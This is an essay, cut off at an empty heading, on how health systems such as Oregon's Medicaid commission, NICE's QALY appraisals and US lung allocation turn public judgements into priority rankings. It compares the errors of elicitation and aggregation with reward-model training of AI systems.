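# What public rationing exercises show about specifying machine values by aggregated ranking

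## How public judgements are turned into a priority order

Rationing, or priority setting, in health care means deciding which treatments a health system will pay for, or which patients will receive a scarce good, when there is not enough for everyone. Since the late 1980s, several governments have tried to do this openly and by rule, and some have based their rules on what ordinary people say they value. *Priority setting in health care* (Sabik and Lie, 2008) reviews eight such efforts, in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the US state of Oregon.

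Some of these governments wrote down principles, such as severity or solidarity, and left others to apply them. Other governments also named the services they would fund. The most ambitious method is to collect judgements from many people, turn them into numbers and compute one order of priority, called an aggregated ranking. AI developers now use a similar method to give their systems values. Health systems have used aggregated ranking in public for more than thirty years, and patients and voters have been able to object to the results.

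### Why scarcity forces an order

Sandman (2017), in *Prioritising, Ranking and Resource Implementation*, gives an example with five treatments, A to E. Each treatment has 100 patients who need it and costs €100,000 in total, and the budget is €300,000. If officials rank the treatments and pay from the top, the money covers A, B and C. The point where it runs out, after C, is the funding line.

Swedish guidelines suggest reducing coverage gradually down the list instead, treating all the patients who need A, 80 of those who need B, 60 who need C, 40 who need D and 20 who need E. This also costs €300,000. Sandman objects that 60 patients now go without B or C so that 60 others can have D or E, which the ranking places lower. Anyone who trusts the ranking should therefore stop coverage at the line. Sandman does allow partial coverage close to the line, because real rankings contain mistakes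 and nobody knows exactly where they are.

The shortage of organs is physical. American surgeons performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, while more than 100,000 people were waiting, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Newsday reports that thousands die on the list every year. A heart can't be divided between two patients, so each organ needs a queue with one patient at the front.

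### The chain and three cases

An allocation system is any procedure, computerised or not, for deciding who receives a scarce good. Systems based on public judgement follow roughly the same steps. People answer questions about what they value, which researchers call elicitation. Analysts turn the answers into numbers and average them. They then use a formula to combine the averages with facts such as costs and survival rates, giving each option a score. Officials rank the options by score and either fund those above a cut-off or work through them in order.

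Three cases have left the best records.

Oregon set out around 1990 to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to every resident below the federal poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer services. A state commission ranked about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments after public hearings, town meetings and a telephone survey. Sabik and Lie report that the commission abandoned its first method after a public outcry over the list it produced.

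The second case is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a unit of health gain that lets officials compare a cancer drug with a hip operation. British drug appraisal relies on it heavily.

The third is the allocation of donated organs. American policy has given each lung patient a single score for each donor since 9 March 2023, according to the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA).

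### The QALY and the cost-effectiveness ratio

The number of QALYs is the number of years lived multiplied by a health-state weight, which measures how good or bad it is to live in a given state of health. Full health has a weight of 1, death has a weight of 0, and a state that people think is worse than death has a weight below 0. *Annexe 3* (2020), part of a UK government review of how to value a year of life, explains that two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY.

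A patient who will live ten more years with a painful condition whose weight is 0.5 has 5 QALYs ahead of her. A drug that raises the weight to 0.8 without lengthening her life would give her 8, a gain of 3. If the drug costs £90,000 more than her present care, its cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost divided by the QALYs gained, is £30,000 per QALY.

Whether that is good value depends on a threshold. NICE, the institute that judges new treatments for the English health service, now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the drug would be a plausible candidate. For very rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000. Public answers supply the weights in this system but don't set the threshold. The British government chose the new standard range, the first change since NICE opened 26 years earlier.

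Multiplying years by a weight reflects people's preferences accurately only under certain conditions. *Annexe 3* sets these out. One is that the share of life a person would give up for better health stays the same however much life is left, so someone who would swap ten years of illness for seven healthy ones must also swap twenty for fourteen. Another is indifference to risk, which means a coin toss between 25 healthy years and one healthy year must be worth exactly 13 healthy years for certain. Experiments contradict both conditions. People tend to prefer the certain 13 years, and the value they put on a state of health changes with how long it lasts. The calculation therefore introduces some distortion into individual valuations before they are averaged.

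British patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Each question has five possible answers, which makes 3,125 possible combinations. The weight for each combination is set in advance, using the judgements of a separate sample of the public. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 people about 102 of these combinations and used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest. They dropped any answer that the participant wanted to reconsider on looking back.

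NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new weights, as ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* reports. The old weights came from interviews in the 1990s. The Office of Health Economics commentary *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less. Changes in the questionnaire and the interview method may explain part of the shift. The new weights will make some treatments look better value and others worse, even though their effects on patients have not changed.

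### Five ways of asking

- On a *rating scale*, a person places a state of health between two end points. Oregon's interviewers used 0 for "as bad as death" and 100 for good health. One of their questions, which the US Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, reprinted, runs roughly as follows: you can go anywhere and do anything, but you have trouble falling asleep or staying asleep; what score would you give?
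- A *standard gamble* sets a certain state against a risky cure. Would you live with frequent migraines, or take a treatment with an 80 per cent chance of full health and a 20 per cent chance of death? The interviewer varies the odds until the person cannot choose. If that happens at 80 per cent, the weight for migraine is 0.8. The example comes from the University of Sheffield's *Useful Terminology and Acronyms*, a teaching glossary.
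- A *time trade-off* replaces risk with years. Would you rather have ten years with frequent migraines or seven in full health? A person who cannot decide has given migraine a weight of 7 divided by 10, or 0.7.
- A *person trade-off* is about other people. How many patients would doctors have to cure of moderate leg pain to do as much good as curing 100 of severe shortness of breath? An answer of 400 makes curing the leg pain worth a quarter as much per patient. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, used this question.
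- A *pairwise comparison* asks only for a choice. Here are two people with different health problems; which of them is healthier? The researchers behind *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* covered 255 states of health in this way, in four European countries.

*Annexe 3* notes that standard gambles commonly give the highest weights, time trade-offs lower ones and rating scales the lowest, at least for states better than death. Rating scales are the easiest to use but have the weakest theoretical basis, because respondents give up nothing by answering. Standard gambles and time trade-offs do require a sacrifice, but respondents' dislike of risk and trouble with probabilities affect their answers.

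The person trade-off also differs in putting the respondent in the position of someone sharing out care. Damschroder and colleagues had 64 Americans think aloud as they answered. Suppose a participant in the time trade-off judges 40 healthy years to be as good as 50 years with paraplegia. That implies a weight of 0.8, and so that saving 125 people with paraplegia is worth no more than saving 100 people without it. When interviewers ask people to compare the two groups directly, they tend to value the lives almost equally. Among participants who compared two life-saving treatments, 5 per cent raised equality, discrimination or similar concerns during the time trade-off, compared with 68 per cent during the person trade-off. That group had only 22 members, and such concerns came up less often when the choice did not set one life against another. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that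 the two questions prompt different kinds of reasoning, rather than the same reasoning with more noise.

Few people can state a person trade-off number outright, so researchers find it through a series of choices. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, asked 500 Chinese adults to choose between giving 100 people one extra year each and giving 100 people ten extra years each. They then halved the second group and asked again, narrowing the gap until the respondent could hardly choose. Someone who cares only about total years should reach that point when the second group has ten people. Across five tasks of this kind, 79 per cent of respondents leaned away from maximising the total. Some people find the exercise offensive. One of Damschroder and colleagues' participants called the person trade-off questions "disgusting" and compared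 them to choosing between one's children.

### From many answers to one score

To rank states of health for a whole population, analysts need one number for each state, and they usually take the mean of people's ratings. The mean can hide disagreement, as an example from the Office of Technology Assessment shows. In one group, everybody rates life in a wheelchair at 0.5, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is as good as perfect health. In another group, half the members rate it at 0 and half at 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, although nobody in the second group gave a rating close to that.

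Pairwise comparisons need an extra step because people judge only which option is healthier, not by how much. Analysts fit a statistical model that scores each option. Options people pick more often score higher, and two options that split people evenly get similar scores.

Then comes the formula. For the QALY it is a division, cost over health gained. For American lungs it is a weighted sum, the composite allocation score, which HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* sets out in full. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 per cent on eight criteria, and each criterion has a weight:

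| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 23.6 |
| Joined the list before the age of 18 | 18.9 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient's hospital | 15.0 |
| Blood type | 4.7 |
| Immune sensitivity to donors' tissue | 4.7 |
| Height | 4.7 |
| Has previously donated an organ | 4.7 |

An adult whose predicted survival after a transplant is half of the five-year maximum gets 11.8 points, half of the 23.6 available. A child gets all 18.9 points for age. The computer adds up each patient's points, and the patient with the highest total is offered the lungs first. If the patient or their transplant team declines, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest total.

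Judgement enters through the ratings as well as the weights. The urgency scale is steeply curved, so a patient likely to live 247 of the next 365 days without a transplant gets less than 8 per cent of the urgency points, while one with only days left gets nearly all of them. A linear scale would give the first patient about a third.

### The same chain in AI systems

Machine values are the criteria and weights by which an AI system prefers one outcome to another. Developers can write them by hand or obtain them from pairwise comparisons, in which a chatbot produces two replies to the same request and a reviewer picks the better one. After many reviewers have made many such comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies so that those the reviewers picked tend to score higher than those they rejected. They then repeatedly adjust the chatbot towards replies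 with high scores. No reviewer looks at most of these later replies, so the reward model's score is used in place of a human judgement.

An AI allocation system can turn public judgements into a priority order more directly. People choose which of two patients should get a kidney, a model fitted to their choices scores every patient on the waiting list, and the scores determine the patients' order on the list.

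In both health-care rationing and reward modelling, people answer narrow questions and analysts pool the answers into one scale. The difference is in how easily people can find mistakes in the resulting order. Oregon printed its order as a list, so anyone could read it and spot an entry that looked absurd. A reward model has no such list, and it can score replies that nobody has yet written, so people find a bad ordering only when they compare the right pair of scores or notice odd behaviour in the finished system.

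### When the order looks wrong

When a computed order places a minor treatment above one that saves lives, the answers may be at fault because people misunderstood the question, or thought about their own health when the decision concerned other people's. Averaging may have hidden a deep disagreement. The formula may leave out something people care about, such as how ill a patient was to begin with. Or the order may be sound and the intuition against it mistaken. Many people feel a duty, known as the rule of rescue, to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever it costs. A calculation that counts unseen patients equally will sometimes conflict with that feeling for good reason.

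Sandman's analysis suggests that there may also be no uniquely right order. Criteria such as severity and unmet need can overlap, or the people who chose them may never have decided how much of one outweighs a given amount of the other.

When a priority order seems wrong, the right repair depends on the cause. If the public's answers were poor, officials should ask better questions. If the arithmetic was wrong, they should recalculate, and if the formula was wrong, they should add a term or a fixed limit. If the order is sound and the intuition against it is mistaken, they should keep the order and explain it. Officials can also move the offending item by hand, which removes the complaint in any of these cases but leaves its cause unexamined.

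## Oregon's telephone survey and its health-state weights

Oregon's commission wanted to rank treatments by how much they improved patients' lives. Doctors could estimate what would happen to a patient with and without each treatment, but the commission wanted the public to decide how bad each outcome was. Haas and Hall (1992) supported this division of labour in *The Oregon Plan*, an Australian review of the scheme, arguing that lay people know too little to rate medical procedures but can judge what relief from pain or better mobility is worth.

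Researchers at Oregon State University surveyed the public by telephone in early 1990. They dialled random numbers, made about 4,500 calls in two to three weeks and completed 1,001 interviews, each lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Congress later asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine Oregon's plan, and *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* reports the Office's check of the survey. About a quarter of the people who answered the phone refused to take part, and about a fifth didn't finish. Nobody knows how they differed from those who finished, because most hung up before giving any details.

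### What the interviewers asked

Participants rated six functional limitations, such as needing a wheelchair, and 23 symptoms, such as headaches, from 0 to 100. Interviewers told them to imagine having each problem permanently, with no others.

Most of the items came from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. In 1974 and 1975 their interviewers visited 866 adults in the San Diego area and asked them to rate written cases. Each case combined a symptom with some level of mobility, physical activity and social activity. The researchers used 343 of the 945 possible combinations, gave each participant about 40, and fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each element subtracted from perfect health.

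To score a patient on this scale, you start at 1 and subtract. For someone who has a cough, spends most of the day in bed, and can wash and dress but not work, you subtract 0.257 for the cough, 0.077 for being in bed and 0.061 for being unable to work, which leaves 0.605.

Oregon's researchers shortened the descriptions so that people could follow them by ear. They also added questions on drugs and alcohol, sexual performance, sleep and worry. They tested the new version in fewer than 100 calls before the survey.

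The California scale may have had its own flaw. *Social evaluation of health care versus personal evaluation of health status* compared it with Norwegian and Australian answers to person trade-off questions. Judged against those answers, the scale seemed to place health states too close to the middle, deducting too much for minor complaints and too little for grave ones. Oregon kept most of the items but changed the method, so its weights did not necessarily have the same flaw. Still, its participants deducted almost exactly as much for stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea as for a bad burn over large areas of the body.

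### From ratings to weights

Each interview began with a description of the best possible state, with no restrictions and no health problems. The researchers then measured each symptom against the participant's own score for that state:

weight = −(score for best state − score for symptom) ÷ 100

A participant who rated the best state 90 and trouble talking 72 produced a weight of −0.18 for trouble talking. The commission averaged these weights over all participants. An Oregon weight is a deduction from full health, so −0.18 corresponds to 0.82 on the QALY scale.

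The interviewers asked about functional limitations differently. They described several problems at once, asked for a score, then removed one problem and asked again. The Office calls these nested questions. The researchers calculated the weight of each problem by subtracting one score from the next. The scores below are for an invented participant and are close to Oregon's real averages. The interviewers started with the bottom row and worked up.

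| Situation | Score | Weight of the added problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best state | 100 | |
| In bed, or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else | 44 | −0.56 |
| Also needs help to eat or go to the bathroom | 33 | −0.11 |
| Also has to stay in a hospital or nursing home | 28 | −0.05 |
| Also loses consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 17 | −0.11 |

The wheelchair item gets the largest share because the researchers compared it with perfect health, while they compared each of the others with a life that was already very restricted. When this participant reaches coma, only 28 points remain, so even a score of 0 would give coma a weight of −0.28. If the interviewers had built up the same situation in a different order, the same person with the same opinions could have produced quite different weights.

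### Weights that nobody chose

Of the 27 weights the Office could compare, 15 were within 20 per cent of California's. Three were far from California's, and all three involved the nested questions.

| Problem | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else | −0.560 | −0.077 |
| Walker or wheelchair under your own control | −0.373 | −0.060 |
| Loss of consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | −0.114 | −0.407 |
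| Bad burn over large areas of the body | −0.372 | −0.367 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | −0.370 | −0.290 |
| Trouble talking | −0.188 | −0.237 |
| Glasses or contact lenses | −0.055 | −0.101 |
| Trouble with drugs or alcohol | −0.455 | not asked |

Both wheelchair items came last in their series, so the researchers measured them against the best state. Loss of consciousness was the only symptom they measured against other serious problems.

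Oregon's weights are odd if read as a list of public values. Losing consciousness is rated less bad than being overweight or having acne (−0.215), and having to stay permanently in a hospital or nursing home (−0.049) is rated slightly less bad than wearing glasses. Very likely few Oregonians believed either of these, and no interviewer asked them to make either comparison.

The figure of −0.114 measures how much worse life becomes when blackouts or coma strike someone who is already bedridden, in an institution and unable to eat without help. The problem arose when the commission applied it to other patients. For someone with all four problems, the deductions add up to 0.829, which is about what participants said. For someone with seizures and no other problem, the deduction is still only 0.114. A treatment that stopped the seizures would be credited with a gain of 0.114 under Oregon's weights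 and 0.407 under California's, over three and a half times as much.

Adding the weights can also exaggerate how bad a health state is. For a patient with bad burns who is in hospital, in bed and needs help with eating, the deductions total 1.087. This total rates the patient's life as worse than death, although participants could not give any state a score below 0. The Office notes that some researchers multiply instead of adding, which would keep the result above 0.

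California's figures are also an imperfect standard. Kaplan's cases combined limitations with symptoms, so a person in bed with a paralysed leg would lose 0.077 for being in bed and 0.333 for the leg. The total of 0.410 is much closer to Oregon's 0.560 than 0.077 alone. Part of the gap between the two surveys therefore comes from how each divided the loss between a disability and its cause, and no single weight from either survey represents the public's view of life in a wheelchair.

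Subtraction can't explain why "trouble with the use of drugs or alcohol" received the second-heaviest weight in the survey, because interviewers asked about it on its own. The wording may be the reason, since it could cover anything from an occasional bad night to a life-threatening addiction. Ratings for this item also varied more than for any other, according to the main chapter of the Office's evaluation, which Terdal (2024) submitted to Oregon legislators in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

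Interviewing more people would not have solved these problems, because the survey asked the wrong question and a larger sample would only have made the answer more precise. The average for loss of consciousness was already precise. The chapter gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as −0.126 to −0.102.

The close agreement on other items is weak reassurance, because the two surveys asked about different durations. Californians were supposed to rate each problem as it would be on a single day, and Oregonians as if it would last forever. Yet pain when urinating or having a bowel movement had a weight of −0.292 in California and −0.299 in Oregon. The Office suspected that people in both surveys ignored the instruction and pictured the problem as they knew it from experience. California's descriptions of stomach trouble and coughs mentioned fever and chills, which suggest a passing illness,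 and Californians rated those two items as less severe than Oregonians did. If the Office is right, hints in the wording influenced participants more than a direct instruction about time.

### Contradictory answers

Of the 1,001 participants, 381 gave at least one answer that contradicted another. About 13 per cent rated some problem above the best possible state, and 12 per cent rated one below the worst state the interviewer had described. Eight people rated the best state below the worst. In the nested questions, 27 per cent gave a higher score to a longer list of problems than to a shorter one. This mistake was more common with the series of four problems than with the series of three.

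Some of this was probably forgetfulness. Interviewers reminded people what 0 and 100 meant but not what scores they had given earlier. In face-to-face surveys, interviewers sometimes draw a thermometer marked with the participant's own highest and lowest scores. The longest nested questions may also have been too much for a listener to remember. Oregon's participants heard each question once and, unlike those in the recent British survey, could not review their answers.

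These mistakes pulled the average weights towards zero. If someone gave the best state 70 and later gave ear pain 90, the formula produced a weight of +0.20, as though ear pain were better than perfect health. People who used only part of the scale had a similar effect. Someone who scored everything between 50 and 90 could not give any problem a weight heavier than −0.40, because the researchers divided by 100 instead of by that person's own range. The commission's report wrongly said that they had divided by each person's score for the best state.

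Half of participants in poverty gave contradictory answers, compared with 37 per cent of those with higher incomes. The survey reached only about 90 people in poverty, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Medicaid recipients and members of ethnic minorities also contradicted themselves more often than others.

The commission kept every answer because it wanted a sample that represented the state, and it reported that removing contradictory answers made little difference to the weights. Dropping everyone who contradicted themselves would have left 620 people and excluded a larger share of the poor, whose medical care would depend on the list. Keeping everyone meant that the average included noisier answers from poorer people. A better interview would have avoided the choice between a less representative sample and noisier data.

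The commission overruled the public on one item, taking prescribed medicine or following a prescribed diet. Participants gave it a weight of −0.123, but the commissioners set it to 0, partly because they did not think it a serious problem and partly because they thought it counted the same illness twice. The second reason is a good one, but it also applies to other items. For example, the list included both needing a wheelchair and having a paralysed leg, and a patient might need the wheelchair because of the leg.

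### Whether the errors changed any decisions

The Office tested how much the faulty answers had affected the ranking by correcting them and ranking the treatments again. If a participant had rated any problem above the best state, the analysts assumed the best state should have been 100. If a participant had rated any problem below the worst state, they set the worst state to 0. They also divided each person's scores by the range that person had used and dropped contradictory answers to the nested questions.

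The corrected weights were generally more negative. The weight for being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else went from −0.560 to −0.653, and the weight for a bad burn went from −0.372 to −0.448. Of the 709 condition-treatment pairs, 49 moved by ten or more lines. No treatment gained or lost coverage with the funding line at 587, where Oregon had proposed to put it.

One reason is that the survey supplied only part of each score. To calculate the benefit of a treatment, the commission combined the weights with doctors' estimates of how patients would be after five years. Terdal's copy of the chapter includes the sum for surgery on chronic middle-ear infections, with these estimates:

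| Outcome after five years | Value | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble thinking and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, a benefit of 0.241. Fewer deaths account for 0.14 of that, and survey answers could not affect this part because death is defined as 0. Increasing the weight for trouble thinking by a fifth would raise the benefit only to about 0.256.

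The ranking method limited the damage further. The Office's test, like Oregon's later method, first sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, such as care that prevents death. The weights affected only the order within each category. Changing the weights could therefore change a treatment's coverage only if the funding line fell within its category.

This is good evidence that contradictory answers did little harm at that funding line. It is much weaker evidence about the nested questions, because the analysts removed people's contradictions but still calculated the weights by subtraction. The weight for loss of consciousness barely changed, from −0.114 to −0.128. Among the 620 people who had made no mistakes, it was −0.117. These participants had understood the questions and answered consistently, but the method still made coma look milder than acne. Checking answers for consistency can't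 reveal this kind of error. The Office found it by comparing Oregon's weights with those from a survey that asked its questions differently.

The result also depends on where the cut-off was. Oregon's plan allowed it to move with the budget, and a reshuffle that was harmless at line 587 could have mattered if the cut-off had been elsewhere. Treatment for painful periods, for example, was at line 574, and using only women's ratings of the symptoms would have moved it down ten lines, almost to the cut-off.

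Other changes to the weights had larger effects. When the Office used only the ratings of people who had lived with each problem, the number of pairs that moved by ten lines fell from 49 to 45, but six pairs changed coverage. Oregon's analysts found that setting every survey value to 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places. Federal officials cited this result when they refused the plan in August 1992.

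The public also rated a narrower condition than the one doctors used in their predictions. Participants rated "a painful or weak condition of the back or joints", while the doctors' description also covered pain, stiffness, weakness or numbness in the chest, stomach, neck, hips and limbs. The Office thought the public might have given the longer description a heavier weight. Correcting the participants' answers could not fix this, because the error was in how the commission matched the two descriptions.

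The Office concluded that Oregon should not yet use the weights to set priorities, even though coverage had not changed in its own test. It worried more about the differences between groups and the signs that participants had ignored how long a problem would last than about the contradictions, which analysts could partly correct.

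## The 1990 cost-effectiveness ranking and why it was rejected

In May 1990 Oregon's commission issued a draft list that ranked about 1,600 condition-treatment pairs by cost relative to health benefit, using the survey weights as one input. The commission soon withdrew the list and used a different method to produce the 709-line version that federal officials later rejected.

Accounts differ on who rejected the draft. Sabik and Lie point to a public outcry. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, write that the order conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, both doctors and lay members. Both had worked on the plan since 1989, so they were well placed to know, though they were writing 17 years after the draft. The two accounts are compatible, and people have disagreed much more about what was wrong with the list.

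### Cost divided by benefit

The method came from health economics. In *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices*, Weinstein and Stason (1977) proposed setting priorities by the ratio of net cost to net health benefit. Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process* that, in theory, working down such a ranking produces as much health as the budget allows.

Oregon's formula appears in the Office of Technology Assessment chapter that Terdal submitted:

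score = C ÷ (NB × D)

- *C* is the cost of the treatment in dollars. Most figures came from Medicaid's own records and covered hospital care, drugs and other services for as long as the benefit lasted. The commission sorted the pairs into 14 cost bands and used the midpoint of each band.
- *NB* is the net benefit, which the commission worked out from the survey weights and the doctors' five-year estimates.
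- *D* is the number of years the benefit lasts. For a permanent cure, the commission counted from the usual age at diagnosis to 75. For a hip replacement it counted about ten years, because the patient would then need another.

Multiplying net benefit (NB) by duration (D) gives the number of QALYs, so the score was the cost per QALY, and a lower score meant a higher priority. The operation for chronic middle-ear infections cost $1,500 and had a net benefit of 0.241 lasting 69 years, which implies a patient aged six. It therefore produced 16.63 QALYs at $90.20 each.

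This result depends heavily on how many deaths the doctors expected surgery to prevent. If surgery made no difference to deaths and the extra survivors were in perfect health, the net benefit would fall to 0.101 and the cost per QALY would rise to about $215. The formula also assumes that the difference doctors expected after five years would last unchanged until the patient was 75.

### Tooth capping and appendectomies

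The best-known complaint was that capping a tooth with exposed pulp ranked alongside operations that save lives. David Hadorn, a physician, analysed the example in *Setting health care priorities in Oregon*, an article published in 1991. His figures for tooth capping and for removing an inflamed appendix give the following result:

| | Tooth capping | Appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $38 | $5,744 |
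| Net benefit | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Years of benefit | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs | 0.32 | 46.6 |
| Cost per QALY | $119 | $123 |

For the price of one appendectomy, Medicaid could cap 151 teeth. The teeth would yield about 48 QALYs and the appendectomy about 47, so the two rank side by side on value for money. The arithmetic is correct, and it counts one capped tooth as less than 1 per cent of an appendectomy, so it doesn't treat a tooth as equal to a life. In university lecture notes on cost-effectiveness, Baker (1999) similarly reports that surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the mother, cost as much as capping 105 teeth.

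Oregon's list would have been stranger if the commission had discounted future benefits, as economists usually do. It instead gave a year of health in the distant future the same value as a year of health now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, 48 years of benefit count as about 18, and four years count as about 3.5. An appendectomy would then cost about $328 per QALY and a capped tooth about $134, which would have put tooth capping well above appendectomies.

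### Importance and value for money

One defence of the list is that its critics misread it. *The Oregon Plan* explains that a high place meant a treatment gave more extra health per dollar, not that it saved more lives or prevented more illness than those below it. David Eddy, a physician and health policy analyst, made a similar argument in 1991. As Baker summarises him, some critics had ignored the cost side of the comparison, and people who already know which treatments should come first do not need cost-effectiveness analysis.

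The critics had some excuse, because the law that created the commission called for services ranked "from the most important to the least important", and the commission ranked them by cost-effectiveness. Most people would call an appendectomy far more important than a capped tooth, and by Oregon's own figures it does about 145 times as much good.

DiPrete and Coffman, of the commission's staff, drew the stronger conclusion that the calculation could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not how important it was to treat it. They complained that very cheap, very effective treatments for minor conditions, such as misaligned teeth caused by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive, moderately effective treatments for very serious ones.

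The staff's complaint is wrong if taken literally, because importance enters the formula through net benefit, and curing a minor problem can never have a large one. But the formula lets a low enough price make up for any benefit, however small. If a cap had cost $19 instead of $38, tooth capping would have moved far ahead of appendectomies without doing any more for patients. The complaint makes more sense as an objection to this trade-off. That position is reasonable, but anyone who holds it has to accept that the same budget will sometimes produce less health in total.

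*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996), which reports two surveys of economics students, suggests that misreading was not the main problem. In the first survey, students valued three states of health using a rating scale, a standard gamble or a time trade-off. The researchers then used each student's answers to construct rationing choices between two treatments that the student should have found equally good. For instance, someone who gave a condition a weight of 0.9 should think that curing ten people of it does as much good as saving one person from fatal appendicitis.

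The students firmly rejected these equivalences. When choosing, they valued treating severely ill people between ten and 100,000 times as highly as their earlier answers implied. In the appendicitis example, that means between a hundred and a million cures for each life saved. The students could see the trade-off and had supplied the numbers themselves. Economics students are not typical of the public, but they should be less likely than most people to overlook costs.

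### The rule of rescue

Hadorn's explanation was that cost-effectiveness conflicted with the rule of rescue. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term in 1986, after working on official assessments of new medical technology. He had noticed that decision-makers would consider efficiency when a treatment improved lives, but would not refuse a life-saving treatment solely because it was inefficient. "We throw a rope to the drowning," he wrote (quoted in Charlton 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*). Jonsen thought the impulse to rescue had great moral significance, but worried that it was becoming a compulsion, more instinctive than rational.

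According to März, Holm and Schlander (2021) in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, Hadorn changed the idea in two ways. He treated the rule as a fact about human psychology, whereas Jonsen had been describing the habits of officials. He also made it depend on an identified person, arguing that people cannot stand by when such a person's life is visibly in danger and an effective rescue is available.

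In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped Medicaid from paying for most organ transplants. Medicaid then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, which caused a public outcry. Baker presents the priority list as the legislators' attempt to find a method they could defend the next time.

Hadorn's rule explains the reaction to Coby Howard's case better than it explains the reaction to the list. Each line of the list covered people who would fall ill in the future, and nobody could yet know who they were. März and colleagues report a similar objection from Orr and Wolff, who argue that every patient is a statistic at the level of policy. The students in the 1996 experiment also chose between conditions rather than identified people, and they still gave far more weight to saving lives. A general preference for helping people in grave danger, identified or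 not, fits that result better than Hadorn's narrower rule does.

There are two good replies on Hadorn's behalf. März and colleagues suggest that when past patients are highly visible, people may come to see the whole group as identifiable, including those who haven't fallen ill yet. The philosopher Weyma Lübbe points out that funding decisions determine what doctors can do for individual patients. If a state decides not to pay for appendectomies, a doctor will eventually have to turn away a particular patient with appendicitis, and people who read the list may have been imagining that patient.

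Scholars disagree about whether officials should give in to the impulse. Cookson, Tsuchiya and McCabe (2008), in *Public health care resource allocation and the rule of rescue*, consider the question for controversial treatments such as costly new cancer drugs. According to März and colleagues, the three think that applying the rule to public funding lets irrationality into policy. McKie and Richardson argue on the other side that people benefit from believing they live in a caring society, and that attempts to save lives reinforce this belief.

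Eddy tried to resolve the conflict by counting the benefit people get from knowing that others receive the care they need, even when it does nothing for their own health. He called this vicarious utility. Oregon's formula left it out because the survey asked people only to imagine having each problem themselves. Eddy proposed new questions to measure it, so that following the rule of rescue would count as one more benefit in the total.

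Baker doubts that people could answer such questions, which seem even harder than the ones Oregon asked. The students' answers give another reason for caution. If the value of rescue could be anywhere from ten to 100,000 times the measured health benefit, the ranking would depend mostly on this new term, which people were least able to estimate.

### Ratings used as exchange rates

Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, thought the trouble was what the ratings meant. To compare treatments, the formula has to treat a gain of 0.08 for twelve people as roughly equal to a gain of 0.97 for one. Oregon's participants had rated problems from 0 to 100, but nobody had asked them whether they would accept such a trade. Their ratings may show which problems people consider worse, but not how many cures of one problem are worth a cure of another.

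Nord, Richardson and Macarounas-Kirchmann (1992), in *Social evaluation of health care versus personal evaluation of health states*, proposed testing the ratings by working out which exchanges they imply and asking people whether they agree with those exchanges. Participants in Norway and Australia imagined being members of parliament choosing between two units with the same cost. One would save ten people a year from death and restore them to full health, and the other would cure people of a chronic illness. Participants were asked how many people the second unit would have to cure to be as valuable as the first.

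The researchers compared the answers with values from the EuroQol, which used a rating scale. In all eight comparisons, people wanted more cures for each life saved than the ratings implied. Nord and colleagues regard the reaction to Oregon's draft as an informal, real-world test of the same kind.

If they are right, the commission could have kept its formula and replaced the weights. Suppose Oregonians had said that 10,000 capped teeth equal one appendectomy, instead of the 145 implied by the formula. Each cap would then count as about 0.005 QALYs and cost roughly $8,200 per QALY. Appendectomies would rank far ahead, with the same costs and the same formula.

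The 1996 experiment supports part of this diagnosis. Rating scales gave lower values than the other methods for two of the three conditions, but students who had answered standard gambles or time trade-offs also rejected the resulting choices. So the fault isn't limited to rating scales, and it seems to come from using what people say about their own health to choose between patients.

Asking directly about other people has not produced reliable numbers either. The same students' answers implied that one treatment was ten times more beneficial than another in one scenario, and a hundred times more beneficial in others. In Nord and colleagues' survey, one Norwegian group demanded more cures of a severe condition than of a milder one, which makes no sense. Fewer than three in ten people who received the questionnaire returned a usable answer. The answers to direct questions are good evidence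 that Oregon's exchange rates were wrong, but they are not reliable enough to replace those rates.

### Poor data and broad categories

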